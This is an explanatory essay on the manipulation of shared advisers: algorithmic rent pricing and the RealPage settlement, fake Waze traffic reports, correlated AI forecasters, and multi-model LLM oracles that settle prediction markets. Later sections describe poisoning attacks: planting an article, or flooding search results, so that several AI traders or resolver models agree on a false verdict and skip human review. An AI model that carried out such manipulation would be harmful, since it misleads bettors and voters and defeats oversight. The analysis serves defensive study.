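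### How much rents rose

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) used data from 2005 to 2019 on rents, occupancy and which management companies had adopted pricing software. Adopters charged less in downturns and more in recoveries, which suggests the software helped them follow the market. However, a statistical test favoured a model in which users of the same software maximised their joint profit. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that this raised rents by an average of $25 a month on 4.2 million apartments, or about $1.3 billion a year.

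The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination. It estimated the effect at $70 a month per apartment and more than $3.8 billion in total in 2023, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's summary, *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. These figures imply about 4.5 million apartments, so the two estimates differ mainly in the effect per apartment. They aren't independent, because the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) took its estimates of how renters respond to prices from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's work.

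The smaller figure may be easier to explain. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, cited in a PYMNTS article, point out that a nearly full building can't take in many tenants who leave a rival. Landlords with few vacancies compete less to begin with, so they have less to gain by coordinating.

Both estimates depend on a model of what rents would have been without coordination. Sharing accurate information can change rents even when landlords don't collude. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate this effect from that of collusion in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*.

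Prices can even rise without any sharing. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies algorithms that estimate demand with a faulty model and then choose the most profitable price, including in simulations of Boston rentals. As a simple example, suppose each of two landlords can rent 60 − 2*p* + *r* apartments, where *p* is its own monthly rent and *r* is its rival's, both in hundreds of dollars. Ignoring costs, the equilibrium rent is $2,000. If the two rents happened to move together while the algorithms were learning, each algorithm would estimate demand as 60 − *p* and choose $3,000, the same rent the landlords would charge if they colluded.

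### What the settlement changed

RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage paid the government no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Rico (2025). The company maintains that its use of the data pushed rents down (The Real Deal, 2025, *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit*) and says it had already made the required changes to its software.

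The main terms limit what landlords can learn from each other through the software:

- With narrow exceptions, the software can't use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage can train models only on data that is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases.
- Its existing models can't distinguish areas smaller than a state, and new ones can't distinguish areas within the country at all.
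- Landlords must be free to reject recommendations, and any limits on rent increases and decreases must be symmetrical.

A monitor will check compliance for at least three years, and the government can inspect the code.

These rules should also make the software harder to manipulate, although that wasn't their purpose. A landlord's false lease record could now affect a rival's recommendations only through training, at least a year later and mixed with records from across the state. The drawback is that landlords can no longer pool their information about this month's demand.

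North Carolina's attorney general confirmed to WSOC-TV that the state's case was still active. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states has asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement makes their claims moot. In July 2026, the department proposed similar limits for the landlord Willow Bridge. Renters won court approval for settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and these settlements ended the claims against them before a trial could test the evidence.

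### False traffic jams

Navigation apps provide clearer cases of people deceiving a shared adviser. In 2014, two students at the Technion in Israel made the app Waze show a nonexistent traffic jam by creating fake users. In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 smartphones through Berlin, and Google Maps showed nearly empty streets as congested. These were demonstrations, but a resident of Takoma Park, Maryland, told the *Washington Post* in 2016 that he had reported false accidents and speed traps on Waze to keep commuters off his street. Waze blocked him after two weeks.

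Suppose 1,000 drivers can take a main road, which always takes 30 minutes, or a side street, which takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars. If an app sent everyone down the side street because it was empty, the trip would take 40 minutes. An app that accounted for the effect of its own advice would send 500 cars down each route, and both would take 30 minutes. If a false report then added five minutes to the side street's apparent travel time, only 250 cars would use it. The real trip there would take 25 minutes, so a driver who knew the report was false would save five minutes by taking the side street.

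Actual shifts in traffic are harder to measure. In 2018, Leonia, New Jersey, closed many streets to non-residents at rush hour because of traffic it blamed on navigation apps. The closures suggest that shared route advice had a noticeable effect, but traffic can also grow for other reasons.

We know about the false reports because the people responsible talked about them. A resident who reported one fake accident a month and told nobody might never appear in the evidence, so we can't tell from these cases how common such manipulation is.

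### Trading with similar AI forecasters

Traders have more reason to keep quiet about what works. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports what founders of AI forecasting companies told him about their profits. One said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's direction. Alexander believes them, though he notes the second result could be luck.

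These are the founders' own claims, and founders whose AI lost money have less reason to mention it. The rate of return in the first result also couldn't last long, because another seven months of it would turn $2 million into more than $100 billion, far more than other traders on Kalshi could lose.

Profits should also shrink as more traders use similar models. Ten traders who noticed the same mispriced contract would share the profit from correcting it, or the fastest might take it all. There seems to be no good public evidence on how much this has happened.

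Different AI systems seem to make similar forecasts. Alexander asked systems from two companies, FutureSearch and Preseen, how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. This is only one question, and all three may have agreed because they were right. But AI forecasters are usually built on a few leading models and can read the same websites, so they may also make the same mistakes. Someone who already held a contract could exploit this by planting an article that leads several AI traders to buy, then selling to them.

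### AI tools that read the same prices

The market price can become the shared advice. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that a prominent price helps donors, journalists and traders guess what others will do, which can change the outcome. AI tools could speed this up by spreading the price faster and reacting to it in similar ways at about the same time, which would leave less time to correct a false price. Nechepurenko calls the strongest of these claims speculative, and gives examples of AI tools that use market prices but does not measure their effects.

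How fast users can act on a price matters most when manipulation is short-lived. In the 2004 attack on TradeSports, the price recovered within minutes, before many people could have acted on it, though automated tools could have. When a distortion lasts for weeks, how much weight the tools give to the price matters more.

Nechepurenko also proposes an index for predicting which price changes will influence people. It multiplies three numbers that measure how persistent the change is, how one-sided the trading is, and how widely positions are spread among traders. After the June 2024 US presidential debate, the price of a Donald Trump victory on Polymarket rose by 11 points, but only 2 of those points remained after four hours. After the attempt to assassinate him in July, the price rose by 11 points and stayed there. Nechepurenko estimates the index at 0.15 for the first change and 0.68 for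 the second, without direct data on how concentrated the positions were.

The index might be most useful to a manipulator. Suppose someone buys steadily through 50 equal accounts, giving a persistence measure of 1.2 and a one-sidedness measure of 0.95. The index would be 1.2 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 1.1, well above its value after the assassination attempt. A value that high may correctly predict that people will respond to the price, but it doesn't show that their response is justified.

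It is also hard to show that a market price influenced events. The market's probability that Joe Biden would withdraw from the 2024 race rose from 19% before the debate to about 50% the next day, and he later withdrew. But donors and party leaders had also seen the debate and the polls, so his withdrawal doesn't show that the price had an effect. As Nechepurenko acknowledges, measuring that effect would require something that moved the price without changing anything else. The random bets on Manifold moved prices in this way, but those markets were too small to influence an election.

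### AI that decides who wins a bet

When an AI settles a bet, people on both sides have money at stake. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes an existing tool of this kind from UMA, the system that Polymarket uses to settle many of its contracts. The tool is right about 78% of the time, and up to 95% of the time on events with clear data. It also checks its answers against Polymarket's live prices, so a bettor who moved the price just before settlement might be able to influence the verdict.

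Kota tested whether several models would do better than one on 1,189 questions from Kalshi that had already been settled. GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B each received the same search results, with up to ten sources, and answered yes or no. (Kota's results tables call the first model GPT-4o.)

| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% |
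| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after the models read each other's reasoning | 76.1% |

The models' errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, and when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time.

Most of the loss of about 80 correct verdicts in the last row must have existed before the models read each other's reasoning. Only 88 answers changed afterward, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two. Kota blames the poor result on confident models talking others out of correct answers, but these changes are too few to explain it.

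The models were right on 88% of the questions where they all agreed and on 58% of the rest. When they all agreed and their average confidence was above the median, they were right on 551 of 563 questions. Kota suggests automatically settling only questions that meet both conditions and sending the others to people. The 551 of 563 result may be somewhat optimistic because Kota set the cutoff using the same questions, although better models should make fewer errors overall.

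A more serious problem is that the rule was observed only when nobody was attacking the system. All three models read the same sources, so one planted article could mislead them all and produce the confident agreement that bypasses human review. They also tended to answer "no" when they couldn't find confirmation. For example, all three wrongly answered "no" when asked whether the S&P 500 had passed a certain level, because their search had found only old forecasts. Someone betting on "no" might therefore win by filling the search results with irrelevant pages, without publishing anything false.

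### Making a false verdict expensive

People can also settle prediction markets wrongly. In March 2025, Polymarket settled a contract as if Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the US, when it hadn't. About $7 million had been traded on the question. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and proposes a system in which people who vote for a false verdict lose money.

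Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a deposit. If anyone challenges it, voters stake money and decide the outcome. The winning side's stake stays locked for a time, during which anyone can pay a deposit to send the verdict to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer finds the verdict false, the voters who supported it lose their stake. The verdict still stands, but the lost stake can compensate the people the verdict harmed.

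Voters must stake enough to make cheating unprofitable. If a false verdict could bring in at most π and an attacker needs a fraction α of the votes, the total stake must be at least π/α. For example, if α is 0.65, as in UMA, and a false verdict could bring in $650,000, voters must stake at least $1 million in total, so that an attacker would have to risk at least $650,000.

Voters can use the same stake in several markets. If the same $1 million backed two markets, voters with $650,000 of it could corrupt both, gaining $1.3 million but losing their stake only once. The system therefore also limits how much each voter's stake can support across all markets.

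Liu and colleagues applied their rules to 3,029 challenged Polymarket contracts, using the money bet on each as the possible gain from cheating. In 24 cases, UMA's voters didn't have enough stake to make cheating unprofitable. For 99% of the others, a reward of about $20 would attract enough voters if checking the answer with AI cost an average of 20 cents. If people did the checking, at an average cost of $4, the reward would be about $480. The contracts and stakes were real, but the checking costs were simulated.

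The security proof assumes that someone appeals every false verdict and that the reviewer always rules correctly. It also requires an upper limit on what a cheat could gain. The money at risk in the contract may be too low a limit if the cheat could also profit outside it. Suppose Alder would gain $2 million from a false verdict that a county had cut its road budget, because Birch would then ship less salt. If only $650,000 were at risk in the contract, Alder could afford to compensate voters for the stake they would lose.

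A different problem with the 20-cent figure is that Liu and colleagues assume a voter who pays to check the answer always learns the truth. If many voters used the same AI, a single planted article could mislead them all, and honest voters would lose their stakes along with the cheats.
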